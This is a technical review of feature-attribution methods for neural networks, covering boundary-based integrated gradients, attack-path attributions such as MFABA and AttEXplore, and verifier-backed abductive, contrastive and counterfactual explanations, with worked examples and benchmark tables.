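Many neural networks are piecewise linear. Their neurons use the ReLU function, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so each neuron is either on or off. Inputs that turn on the same neurons form a region with flat sides, and the network is linear inside that region. The decision boundary therefore consists of many flat pieces. The gradient at an input is normal to the boundary the network would have if that region's linear function applied everywhere, but a different linear function may take over long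 before that boundary. This is why attacks that recompute the gradient after each step usually beat an attack that takes one big step.

A small loan network illustrates the difficulty. Its score is a + 1 − 5·ReLU(1 − b), where a is income and b is years in the current job, and the lender approves scores above zero. The penalty for short tenure is 5 points at zero years and shrinks linearly to nothing at one year. An applicant with a = 3 and b = 2 scores 4. Slightly shorter tenure would not change her score, so the gradient is (1, 0), which is normal to the line a = −1, an income that nobody can have. The nearest boundary point is about (2.65, 0.27), and reaching it mostly requires shortening her tenure.

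### Two attributions from the nearest boundary point

Wang and colleagues define two attributions. Let c be the predicted class, f_c its score, and x′ the adversarial example nearest to x in L2 distance.

- The **boundary-based saliency map** (BSM) is the gradient of f_c at x′ instead of at x.
- The **boundary-based integrated gradient** (BIG) is the integrated gradient of f_c with x′ as the baseline.

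BSM describes only one piece of the boundary, and a network has many pieces near any input. BIG takes in more of them, because its path crosses several regions and weights the gradient of each by the length of path inside it. For the applicant, the methods give:

| Method | Income | Tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| BSM | 1 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3 | 5 |
| BIG | 0.35 | 3.65 |

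The BIG attributions add up to 4, the number of points by which the applicant's score exceeds the threshold. With the zero baseline, the attributions add up to 8, the difference between her score and that of an applicant with no income and no job.

BIG removes the choice of baseline but still depends on the choice of distance. For the earlier linear model 4a + 3b and the applicant who scores 10, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (4, 6), while BIG gives (6.4, 3.6). The nearest boundary point under L2 lies directly down the gradient, so each BIG attribution is proportional to the square of the feature's weight, and the applicant's income and tenure affect it only through her total score. (A method called IDGI, which according to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) weights features by their squared gradients, would divide the points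 the same way.) If the lender records tenure in decades, BIG's attributions change to (0.17, 9.83), while integrated gradients with a zero baseline still gives (4, 6).

Finding x′ is the hard part. Wang and colleagues run PGD at several radii, then the Carlini–Wagner attack, then AutoPGD (a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size), and keep the closest adversarial example. On CIFAR-10 with a standard ResNet50, PGD alone found examples at an average distance of 0.412. Adding Carlini–Wagner cut this to 0.120, and adding AutoPGD brought no further improvement.

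On ImageNet, attacks on the standard network succeeded for only 72.1% of images. When an attack fails, the program uses the last point PGD reached, so for more than a quarter of the images the "boundary" baseline was a point that the network still classified correctly.

The definition of BSM also doesn't fully match the idea behind it. The boundary between classes c and j is where f_c = f_j, so its normal is the gradient of f_c minus the gradient of f_j, but BSM uses only the gradient of f_c. Suppose the scores for "husky" and "wolf" are 2p + q and 2p − q, where p measures fur and q measures ear shape. The gradient of the husky score is (2, 1), which ranks fur first. But the difference between the two gradients is (0, 2), so fur has no effect on which of these classes scores higher.

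BIG inherits the problem. *MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an attack changes the scores of three classes from 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55 to 0.50, 0.65 and 0.60. The prediction moves from the third class to the second, even though the third class's score rises. BIG's attributions for the third class would add up to −0.05, as if the input's features had counted against the prediction. *MFABA* avoids this by attributing the third class's probability, which depends on the differences between scores and here falls from 0.356 to 0.338. Attributing the margin f_c − f_j would be cleaner still, since it is exactly zero on the boundary.

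### What Proposition 1 proves

Wang and colleagues support their approach with a proposition about when the ordinary gradient is good enough. Write g(x) for the gradient at x. They assume that it changes slowly around the input:

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x′ − x‖ for every x′ within distance δ of x

Proposition 1 then states that if the nearest boundary point x′ lies within δ, and n is the normal there,

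‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x′ − x‖

The proof takes n to be the gradient at x′ and substitutes it into the assumption. So the proposition is the assumption applied to one point, and it adds no information about real networks. The proof also relies on the single-class gradient, which is not the normal to the decision boundary when the network has a separate score for each class.

The bound's usefulness depends on λ, and in a ReLU network the gradient jumps from one region to the next. In the small loan network, the gradient changes by 5 at a distance of 1 from the applicant, so λ is 5 and the bound allows an error of about 8.8. The gradient has length 1, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Adversarially trained networks tend to have steadier gradients, which makes the bound tighter for them.

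Averaging the network's output over many noisy copies of the input also steadies the gradient. For a network with one layer, Wang and colleagues derive an approximate bound on the difference between the gradient at the input and the gradient at the boundary, and this bound shrinks as the noise grows. They find the same trend in a ResNet50 on 500 images. But averaging changes the model, so the gradient lines up with the smoothed network's boundary, which may differ from the original network's.

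### Results on photographs

The main experiment used 1,500 ImageNet photographs that a standard ResNet50 classified correctly, each with a hand-drawn box around the object. Localisation is the area where the box and the pixels with positive attributions overlap, divided by the area they cover together. The other columns give the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box, and the share of the attribution inside the box that is positive. Higher is better for all three measures.

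| Method | Localisation | Share inside the box | Positive share within the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

BSM did no better than the plain gradient, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that one piece of the boundary is not enough. BIG has the best localisation, but this measure gives higher scores to maps with many positive pixels, wherever those pixels are. If the boxes covered half of each photograph, a map with equal numbers of positive and negative pixels scattered at random would score 0.33, and a map that marked every pixel as positive would score 0.50. BIG's attributions are mostly positive regardless of the object, because the attack moves each pixel against its slope. The slope and the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ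 therefore usually have the same sign, which makes their product positive.

The share of positive attribution inside the box does not have this bias. On that measure, BIG beats integrated gradients by 0.04. The smoothed gradient, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image and needs no attack, does slightly better than BIG.

Wang and colleagues also found that photographs on which the plain gradient was closer to the boundary gradient (BSM) had higher localisation and a higher share inside the box, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.46. However, they measured closeness as the plain distance between the two gradients, which tends to be small when both are short. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect how steep the network is around each image.

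Scores based on bounding boxes measure plausibility more than faithfulness. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, their method highlighted both a butterfly and the leaf it was on, and the network may well have used the leaf. Wang and colleagues report that many boxes miss relevant objects or are too large, but they chose boxes because they wanted to know whether the network connects relevant features with the label.

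One of their examples comes closer to testing faithfulness. A photograph shows a black dog and a white dog, and the network labels it "Labrador retriever". Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave positive scores to the white dog's body and a mixture of positive and negative scores to the black dog. BIG ranked the black dog first. When Wang and colleagues removed each dog in turn by hand, the label changed to "English foxhound" without the black dog but stayed the same without the white dog. This supports BIG, but it is only one photograph, and a black baseline works worst for black objects.

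### Following the attack's own path

Adversarial gradient integration (AGI), which Pan, Li and Zhu published in 2021, accumulates gradients along the curved path of a PGD attack from the input to an adversarial example, rather than along a straight line. According to Zhu and colleagues, it needs a lot of computation because it uses attacks aimed at chosen classes. In the ResNet50 experiment, it scored 0.33 for localisation and 0.48 for the share inside the box, below BIG on both.

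Wang and colleagues object that a PGD path is erratic, need not end near the input, and breaks symmetry. The function f(x, y) = xy shows why a bent path breaks symmetry. With an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the straight line gives each feature a credit of 0.5. A path that raises x first and then y gives all the credit to y, because changing x has no effect while y is 0.

BIG can be just as lopsided. If the class changes where xy = 0, the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally close to the input, and an attack returns one of them. BIG then gives all the credit to whichever feature the attack happened to lower. This does not formally violate symmetry, which applies only when the baseline values are equal too, but a user who wants equal features to get equal credit still doesn't get that.

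MFABA also follows the attack, but stops as soon as it can:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and take a small step that raises the loss.
2. Store the new point and its gradient, and repeat until the predicted class changes. This usually takes 3 to 10 steps.
3. For each feature, multiply its change in each step by the average of the gradients at the two ends of that step, and add up the results.

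Zhu and colleagues derive the averaging from a second-order Taylor expansion, which accounts for both the slope and how it changes. To avoid computing second derivatives, they estimate the change in slope as the difference between the gradients at the two ends of each step. The formula then becomes the trapezoid rule, a standard way to approximate an integral. It adds no information about curvature beyond what the stored gradients already contain, but it makes the sum more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the error was 4.2%, compared with 10.2% when using only the first gradient of each step.

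MFABA's main advantage is its speed, which comes from reusing the gradients computed during the attack. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it processed 51.6 images per second, compared with 6.8 for integrated gradients, 0.37 for BIG and 0.28 for AGI. Its drawback is that it does not search for the nearest boundary point.

AttEXplore, from the same research group, uses attacks designed to transfer to other networks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, argue that a minimal attack may cross the boundary at an irregular spot, while a transferable attack crosses at a more typical one. This fits the evidence from the relabelling experiment that transferable perturbations contain patterns useful for recognising the classes. But a faithful explanation has to describe the network under study, and favouring perturbations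 that fool many networks could hide behaviour peculiar to that one.

AttEXplore++, the successor to AttEXplore, replaces its attack with newer transferable ones. The comparison with other methods used the insertion and deletion tests on 1,000 ImageNet images. The networks tested included two convolutional networks, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, MaxViT-T, which is a newer design.

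| Method | Inception-v3, insertion (higher) | Inception-v3, deletion (lower) | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | MaxViT-T, insertion | MaxViT-T, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.227 | 0.027 | 0.112 | 0.023 | 0.530 | 0.172 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.293 | 0.021 | 0.233 | 0.018 | 0.643 | 0.112 |
| BIG | 0.357 | 0.036 | 0.227 | 0.040 | 0.527 | 0.176 |
| MFABA | 0.396 | 0.040 | 0.258 | 0.046 | 0.420 | 0.307 |
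| AGI | 0.423 | 0.042 | 0.379 | 0.045 | 0.608 | 0.166 |
| AttEXplore | 0.461 | 0.029 | 0.412 | 0.031 | 0.588 | 0.129 |
| AttEXplore++ | 0.534 | 0.050 | 0.438 | 0.035 | 0.637 | 0.175 |

On the two convolutional networks, every attack-based method scores better than integrated gradients on insertion, often by a factor of two or more, but worse on deletion. The original MFABA experiments had the same pattern. On ResNet-50, MFABA scored 0.324 for insertion against 0.147 for integrated gradients, but 0.057 against 0.030 for deletion, where lower is better. AttEXplore++ has a better insertion score than AttEXplore but a worse deletion score on all five networks in the study.

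Zhu and colleagues treat insertion as the main measure because networks' vulnerability to adversarial patterns can distort deletion scores. But if deletion rewarded pixels for being easy to exploit, attack-based methods should do well on it, and they do badly. Other researchers prefer deletion. Without an independent reason to trust one test more, the safest reading is that attack-based methods are better at finding pixels that are enough to produce the class and worse at finding pixels whose removal destroys it. The smoothed gradient has the best deletion score on all three networks in the table, and on MaxViT-T it beats every attack-based method on both tests.

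The evidence that transferability causes the improvement is also weak. Zhu and colleagues tried seven transferable attacks within their framework, but on MaxViT-T, plain PGD scored higher on insertion (0.540) than six of them. They also chose different attacks for different networks, apparently based on these same scores, which biases the comparison in favor of AttEXplore++.

Much of the recent work on integrated gradients does not use adversarial attacks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies the variants by whether they change the baseline, the path or both. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, keep an ordinary baseline but introduce the image's broad structure before its fine detail, because a straight-line path introduces both at once and accumulates noisy gradients. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages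 over many baselines between a starting reference and the input. Attack-based paths still serve as comparisons. *FRInGe* (2026) compares its method with AGI and with IG², which builds its path towards a counterfactual.

### The dispute over adversarial baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues warned against adversarial baselines in 2017. They recommend a baseline with a near-zero score, but point out that an adversarial example can have one too. Someone could slightly perturb a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, then use it as the baseline for explaining a photograph of an elephant. The attributions could then contain artefacts of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore want a baseline that contains no signal, so that everything in the explanation comes from the input.

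Unlike the baseline in that example, BIG's baseline is a perturbed copy of the input, so no microscope can show up in the explanation. The perturbation can still affect the explanation, because BIG multiplies each pixel's average slope by the amount the attack changed that pixel. A pixel that the attack didn't change gets no attribution, just as a black pixel gets none with a black baseline.

Wang and colleagues reply that an explanation should identify which features put the input on its side of the boundary, and that a nearby boundary point is the natural comparison for this purpose. A black image is far from the input, and the path from it may cross boundaries that have little to do with the prediction. This reply works well if a user asks why the network predicted this class rather than the closest alternative. It works less well if the user asks what in the picture the network recognizes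 as a dog, because a boundary point still contains nearly all of the dog.

The baseline is very near the original image. The average attack distance for the standard ImageNet network was 0.548. Spread over an image's roughly 150,000 values, that is a root-mean-square change of 0.0014, or about a third of one brightness level on the usual 0 to 255 scale. BIG thus describes the network's behaviour among images whose differences no screen could display. If the flip at the end of that path is a quirk of the kind Nakkiran built, BIG will divide the change in score among the pixels that the quirk depends on, and completeness will still hold. Checking whether the flip survives random alterations would again be a sensible precaution.

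Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that the ideal baseline is the closest boundary point that also lies within the range of real data. Their search starts from a real example and moves towards randomly chosen examples of the opposite class, taking smaller steps as the model's probability approaches 0.5, then picks the closest of the boundary points it has found. In tests on artificial data with two or three features, and on simulated brain images, baselines chosen this way gave attributions that were all positive, while badly placed ones gave a mixture of signs.

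Positive attributions are less informative than they seem, because one would expect them whenever the baseline lies straight down the gradient. Morasso and colleagues themselves advise looking separately at the average gradient and the difference from the baseline to see whether raising a feature helps or hurts.

They did not test real photographs, where their condition is hardest to meet. The boundary points nearest to a photograph differ from it only by the faint noise of an ordinary adversarial attack, and are probably off-distribution. A search that moves towards real examples of another class would avoid this noise, but its baseline would be a blend of photographs. An explanation of the elephant could then contain parts of the microscope, the artefact that Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to rule out.

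## Explanations backed by a proof that no attack exists

An attack can disprove an explanation but can't confirm one. Suppose an explanation picks out some of an image's pixels as the reason for its label. If an attack flips the prediction by changing only other pixels, then the chosen pixels don't guarantee the label. A failed attack doesn't prove that they do, because the search may have missed a change that flips the prediction. Fel and colleagues note that it is not uncommon for attacks to fail.

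A verifier can prove that no allowed change to the input would flip the prediction. Researchers in formal explainability, a field that applies logic and automated reasoning to machine learning models, use such proofs to find features that guarantee a prediction.

### How a verifier reaches a proof

An exact verifier rewrites the network as equations and inequalities and passes them to a solver. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use an encoding for ReLU neurons. For a neuron with weighted input w·x + b, output y and two helper variables s and z, the conditions are

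w·x + b = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

if z = 1 then y = 0, and if z = 0 then s = 0

The variable z is 1 when the neuron is off and 0 when it is on. The solver looks for an input that satisfies the conditions for every neuron, keeps the locked features at their original values and gives another class the highest score. Such an input is a successful attack, so if the solver proves that there is none, no attack exists. Twenty neurons have about a million on-off patterns, and 300 have more than 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, but this growth still makes exact verification slow on large networks.

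Other verifiers are faster because they only compute ranges. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each feature may take and computes, layer by layer, the range each neuron's output must lie in. The small loan network from earlier has the score a + 1 − 5·ReLU(1 − b), and the applicant has a = 3 and b = 2. If each feature can move by 0.5, then 1 − b stays negative, the penalty stays at zero, and the score lies between 3.5 and 4.5, so no change of that size can make the network deny her the loan.

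These ranges are often too wide, because the method ignores how neurons depend on one another. For example, ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1) equals 1 for every a between 2 and 4. Interval bounds put the first term between 2 and 4 and the second between 1 and 3, so the computed range for the difference is −1 to 3. When a verifier of this kind fails to prove that a prediction is safe, an attack may or may not exist.

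### Features that guarantee a prediction and features that can change it

Let v be the input and f the model. An abductive explanation is a set A of features for which

f(x) = f(v) for every input x that agrees with v on A

and which would lose this guarantee if any feature were left out. A contrastive explanation is a set C of features for which

f(x) ≠ f(v) for at least one input x that agrees with v everywhere outside C

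and which would lose this property if any feature were left out. Both are smallest by inclusion, so another explanation of the same kind may contain fewer features.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) motivates such definitions with an informal explanation that matched both an approved and a declined loan application. An abductive explanation cannot have this fault, because every input that matches it gets the same prediction.

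*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that a set of k features can change the prediction only if there is an adversarial example within L0 distance k. The features altered by the smallest L0 change therefore form a contrastive explanation, but those altered by the smallest L2 change may not. For the applicant who scores 10 under the model 4a + 3b, the smallest L2 change alters both income and tenure, although changing either one alone by enough would reverse the decision.

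Two small models with binary features show how the two kinds of explanation differ. The first is from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026), and the second has the same structure as an example in the 2018 paper.

| Model | Input | Output | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 and x2) or x3 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | {2} and {3} | {2, 3} |
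| x1 or x2 | (1, 1) | 1 | {1, 2} | {1} and {2} |

In the first model, changing either x2 or x3 to 1 flips the output, so guaranteeing the output requires fixing both at 0. In the second model, the output changes only if both features become 0, so fixing either one at 1 is enough.

Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. Every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each of them and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Likewise, every contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones. If a set A shared no feature with some contrastive explanation C, all of C could vary while A stayed fixed, and the prediction could flip, so A would not guarantee the prediction. If A shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, the prediction cannot flip while A is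 fixed.

Given this duality, a single change that flips the prediction may not show which features guarantee it. In the first model, an attack that changes x2 finds a true counterfactual, but any set of features that guarantees the output must also include x3. In the second model, the only minimal flip changes both features, which can easily suggest that the prediction needed both when either was sufficient. The full list of contrastive explanations would correct both errors, because the full list of abductive explanations can be derived from it.

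Duality also helps to expose discrimination. If changing race alone could reverse a decision, {race} is a contrastive explanation, so every abductive explanation must include race. A lender could hide the discrimination by giving a true counterfactual about income, but not by giving a true abductive explanation. The protection is weaker if changing race reverses the decision only when income changes too. Income is then an abductive explanation by itself, as in the second model, and the lender could report it without mentioning race.

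### Testing one feature at a time

The standard way to find an abductive explanation is a deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its original value.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier whether any change to the free features flips the prediction.
3. If such a change exists, fix the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature. The features that are still fixed at the end are the explanation.

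On (x1 and x2) or x3 at (1, 0, 0), the algorithm runs as follows:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Can the output flip? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | No | Leave x1 free |
| x2 | x3 = 0 | Yes, at (1, 1, 0) | Fix x2 again |
| x3 | x2 = 0 | Yes, at (1, 0, 1) | Fix x3 again |

The result is {2, 3}. One pass is enough because freeing more features can only make the prediction easier to flip, so a feature that had to stay fixed earlier must still stay fixed later. The result can depend on the order in which features are freed. For the function "x1 or x2" at the input (1, 1), freeing x1 first gives {2}, and freeing x2 first gives {1}.

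The algorithm needs one verifier query per feature. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) also describes a version that tests features in groups, which takes fewer queries when the explanation is small compared with the input. If a query times out, the algorithm fixes the feature again, as it would if the verifier had found an attack. The final set still guarantees the prediction but may include unnecessary features. Replacing the verifier with PGD would lose the guarantee, because each attack that PGD missed would free a feature that should have stayed fixed.

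Finding the abductive explanation with the fewest features is much harder. Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) explain that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so it would probably remain hard even with a verifier that answered every query instantly.

### Guarantees within a distance

An ordinary abductive explanation must hold however far the free features move, which can make it uninformative. Huang and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when 0 < x1 < 2 and 4·x1 ≥ x2 + x3. At the input (1, 1, 1), the only abductive explanation contains all three features, because a large enough value of x2 or x3 would flip the output. If the L1 distance from the input is at most 1, fixing x1 alone guarantees the output.

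The second kind of result is called a distance-restricted explanation. Its definition is the same except that x must lie within a distance e of v, and duality still holds. The restriction also connects abductive explanations to ranking features by attack size, because a set of features suffices within distance e exactly when Robustness-S, computed for all the features outside the set, is greater than e. A proven lower bound on Robustness-rest is therefore a guarantee, unlike the value PGD finds.

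The attack sizes for the applicant who scores 10 were 2 when both features could change, 2.5 for income alone and 3.33 for tenure alone. They determine her explanations at every L2 distance:

| Distance e | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | None | The empty set |
| From 2 to just under 2.5 | {income, tenure} | {income} and {tenure} |
| From 2.5 to just under 3.33 | {income} | {income} |
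| 3.33 or more | {income} and {tenure} | {income, tenure} |

Below a distance of 2, no feature has to stay fixed, so the abductive explanation is empty. A user who chooses too small a distance learns that the prediction is robust but not which features it depends on. At larger distances the explanation changes twice, although the model and the applicant stay the same. The number of abductive explanations here falls from two to one as the distance grows, which contradicts Huang and Marques-Silva's claim that it never falls. By duality, the number also falls in an example from their paper.

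### The size of network that exact methods can explain

Experiments with exact verifiers have used small networks or inputs with few features:

| Experiment | Network | Input features | Limit on distance | Time per abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2018, tables | One hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons | 9 to 32 | None | 0.06 to 0.85 seconds on average, depending on the dataset |
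| Same paper, pairs of handwritten digits | One hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons | 784 | None | 53 seconds on average |
| Huang and Marques-Silva, aircraft collision avoidance | Six hidden layers, 300 neurons in total | 5 | 0.05 or 0.1 | Up to 80 minutes allowed for each of five queries |
| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026, tables | Hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons | 7 to 60 | None | 0.24 seconds on average |

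Huang and Marques-Silva describe their experiment as an improvement of more than an order of magnitude on earlier work, which had reached about 20 neurons. That is true of the number of neurons, but they had only five features to test and needed guarantees only close to the input. Query times rose as the guarantees extended farther from the input, because the verifier had a larger region to search.

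Other researchers have tried to make the approach practical for images and text. VeriX, by Wu, Wu and Barrett, uses a verifier to find a set of pixels that guarantees a prediction as long as the other pixels change by no more than a set distance. It orders its queries by how sensitive the network is to each pixel. La Malfa and colleagues (2021) look for a set of words that guarantees a text classifier's prediction while the numbers representing the other words vary within set bounds. Bassan and Katz (2023) group neighbouring pixels into bundles, so the verifier has fewer units to test. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) analysed the computational complexity of formal explanations.

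Marques-Silva argues in his survey that theoretical hardness is rarely an obstacle in practice, because modern solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables. This is convincing for some kinds of model, such as random forests, for which he reports that formal explanations were faster to compute than informal ones. It is less convincing for neural networks, and Huang and Marques-Silva consider deep networks the field's most significant failure to scale. The 2026 experiments were not a test of scale, but their networks had only 24 hidden neurons, compared with 10 to 20 in 2018.

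### EVA trades exactness for speed

Fel and colleagues use faster, looser verifiers in their method EVA, which scores features instead of searching for a sufficient set. For an input x of class c, they define the adversarial overlap as the largest lead that any other class can gain over c within a region B around the input:

overlap(B) = maximum over δ in B and c′ ≠ c of [score of c′ at x + δ − score of c at x + δ]

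If this is negative, no attack exists in B. The verifier computes an upper bound on it by taking the highest possible score of any other class and subtracting the lowest possible score of c. A feature's importance is then the drop in this bound when the feature is locked:

EVA(feature) = bound(B) − bound(B with the feature locked)

For the applicant who scores 10 under 4a + 3b, B can be the set of all changes of L2 size up to 2, and the overlap can be the negative of her score. Her score can fall to 0 if both features are free to change, but only to 4 if income is locked and only to 2 if tenure is locked. EVA therefore gives income an importance of 4 and tenure an importance of 2.

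EVA is faster than Greedy-AS because it replaces thousands of attacks with two bound calculations per feature, one of which it can reuse for every feature. It was about 260 times faster on MNIST and 360 times faster on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it was 3 or 28 times faster, depending on which of two tables in the paper is used, because their times for Greedy-AS differ by a factor of ten. Unlike Greedy-AS, EVA can also calculate separate bounds for brightening and darkening, so for a handwritten digit it shows where adding a stroke would favour another class and where removing one would.

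Fel and colleagues prove an optimality result for Robustness-S, assuming that there is only one nearest adversarial example, that the region's radius equals the distance to that example, and that the overlap is exact. Locking a feature that this example changes rules the example out, so the feature gets a positive score, while locking any other feature has no effect and scores zero. If the example changes k features, EVA therefore ranks those k first, and when k or more features are selected, no other selection of the same size has a lower Robustness-S.

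This result is less useful than it sounds because, under L2 or L-infinity, the nearest adversarial example usually changes nearly every pixel, so k is close to the total number of pixels. The theorem then covers only the last few steps of the ranking, when any method has selected almost every pixel. In the loan example, it guarantees only that both features together are the best pair. The theorem also does not apply to Fel and colleagues' experiments, which used a fixed radius and an approximate overlap. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the radius was 0.5 under L-infinity, which is half the distance from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

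Fel and colleagues checked what the verifier contributes by also estimating the overlap with random sampling and with an attack. The attack version also selects features greedily, as Greedy-AS does, so it differs from the verifier version in more than how it estimates the overlap.

| How the overlap is estimated | MNIST, insertion (higher) | MNIST, deletion (lower) | MNIST, Robustness-R (lower) | CIFAR-10, insertion | CIFAR-10, deletion | CIFAR-10, Robustness-R |
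|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier (EVA) | 0.736 | 0.089 | 0.069 | 0.290 | 0.164 | 0.025 |
| Random sampling | 0.621 | 0.101 | 0.067 | 0.270 | 0.184 | 0.022 |
| Attack | 0.572 | 0.237 | 0.063 | 0.283 | 0.162 | 0.024 |

The verifier clearly helps on MNIST insertion, but it has the worst Robustness-R on both datasets. Fel and colleagues tried four verifiers on MNIST and concluded that tighter bounds give better explanations. The tightest verifier scored best on every test, but another scored slightly worse than plain interval propagation on every test despite having much tighter bounds.

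EVA's guarantee is also narrower than an abductive explanation's. The verifier covers the whole region, so no attack can exceed its bound. But EVA's scores are differences between two upper bounds, which can be larger or smaller than the true differences. Even with the tightest verifier, the average bound on MNIST was 1.55, and because this is positive, the verifier could not rule out attacks on a typical image. On ImageNet there is no guarantee, because Fel and colleagues estimate the range of the network's second-to-last layer by sampling and apply the verifier only from there on.

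### Counterfactuals that hold over a region

A verifier can also strengthen a counterfactual. An ordinary counterfactual describes a single altered input, and a small difference in some other feature might undo the change in prediction. The conjunctive counterfactuals of Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) guarantee the new prediction for a set of inputs. Each specifies the features to change, their new values, and a support, which is the set of features that must keep their original values. All other features may take any value.

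For (x1 and x2) or x3 at (1, 0, 0), there are two:

- Change x2 to 1 and keep x1 at 1. The output is then 1 whatever x3 is.
- Change x3 to 1. The output is then 1 whatever x1 and x2 are.

The first shows that changing x2 works only because x1 is already 1. The abductive and contrastive explanations for this input don't show this, because none of them contains x1.

Computing one takes three steps:

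1. Find a contrastive explanation and an altered input that demonstrates the flip.
2. Run the deletion algorithm on the altered input to find an abductive explanation of its new class, but keep the changed features fixed throughout.
3. Report the other features that had to stay fixed as the support.

For the first counterfactual above, step 1 gives {2} and the altered input (1, 1, 0). In step 2, x1 stays fixed because freeing it lets the output return to 0, while x3 can be freed without this happening. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the deletion algorithm can skip the changed features without including any that it doesn't need. If a smaller set guaranteed the new class, it would have to leave out a changed feature. Then changing only some of the features in the set from step 1 would have flipped the prediction, so that set would not have been minimal.

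They tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets, using neural networks and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. It took 0.31 seconds on average for the networks and 2.1 seconds for the trees. For the trees, they also tried listing every altered input with the fewest changes, the literal version of Wachter's closest possible world. This exceeded a five-minute limit in 428 cases, and the completed lists had up to 17,697 entries.

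Explanations with the guarantee usually changed few features. For the networks, the median was one feature and the mean was 2.06. The mean was almost the same, 2.08, for DiCE, a popular method that guarantees only a single point. Wachter's method changed 20 features on average, although it minimised an L1 distance, which is meant to keep the number of changes low. This may be because its numerical search starts at another record and leaves small differences in many columns.

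But the guarantee often covered only a small region. On average, 17% of the features were free to vary for the networks, compared with 58% for the trees. In 22% of the network cases no feature was free, so the guarantee covered only the altered input itself. Choosing altered inputs further from the decision boundary raised the average share of free features to 22% and halved the number of cases with no free feature.

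A conjunctive counterfactual does not minimise how far a feature moves. An explanation that changes only income can count as minimal even if it requires an unrealistically high income. To control the size of the change, the user can set a limit or have the solver find the smallest change that works.

### Large explanations and impossible inputs

Abductive explanations of neural networks tend to be long. In the 2018 experiments on tabular data, they contained 60% of the features on average. Searching for the smallest possible set only reduced the average from 58% to 53% on the nine datasets for which Ignatiev and colleagues computed explanations with and without this search. For handwritten digits, the explanations contained 64% of the pixels, or about 500, and the search for the smallest set did not finish within an hour for any digit.

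The digit explanations also depended heavily on the order in which pixels were tested. When the algorithm started at the top left, it freed most of the upper part of the image and kept the lower part fixed, because the early pixels were easy to free while everything else was still fixed. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre, or with the dark pixels, gave different explanations. All were equally valid. A user who sees only one of them could conclude that the network ignores the top of the image, but the proof shows only that fixing the lower part is enough to guarantee the prediction.

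Some researchers shorten explanations by accepting a weaker guarantee. A probabilistic explanation requires the prediction to hold for most, rather than all, inputs that match the fixed features. Huang and Marques-Silva doubt that anyone will be able to compute such explanations for deep networks.

Explanations are long partly because verifiers consider inputs that could never occur. Izza and Marques-Silva note that verifiers built on automated reasoning treat every combination of feature values as possible. A feature may therefore stay in an explanation only because the prediction would flip for a 20-year-old with 40 years in the same job. Limiting how far inputs can be from the original excludes such extreme cases, but not the faint noise of an ordinary adversarial attack. If a network is so fragile that noise in any small patch can flip its prediction, a sufficient set has to include part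 of every patch, whether or not the network used those pixels to recognise the object.

An abductive explanation remains true when only realistic inputs are considered, because features that guarantee the prediction for every input also guarantee it for every realistic one. At worst, the explanation is longer than it needs to be. A contrastive explanation may become false, because the only inputs that show the prediction flipping may never occur.

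Izza and Marques-Silva describe two alternatives. The verifier can consider only inputs that satisfy stated constraints, or the user can sample inputs from a realistic distribution and accept a probabilistic guarantee. Constraints make explanations shorter, but they can make them unfaithful. For example, the earlier classifier recognises old people only by grey hair. If a constraint learned from data requires grey hair and wrinkles to always occur together, fixing the wrinkles guarantees the prediction, so {wrinkles} is a valid abductive explanation even though the classifier never uses them. This can't happen without constraints, because a minimal set then never includes a feature that the model ignores.

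## Prediction-flipping edits in text and language models

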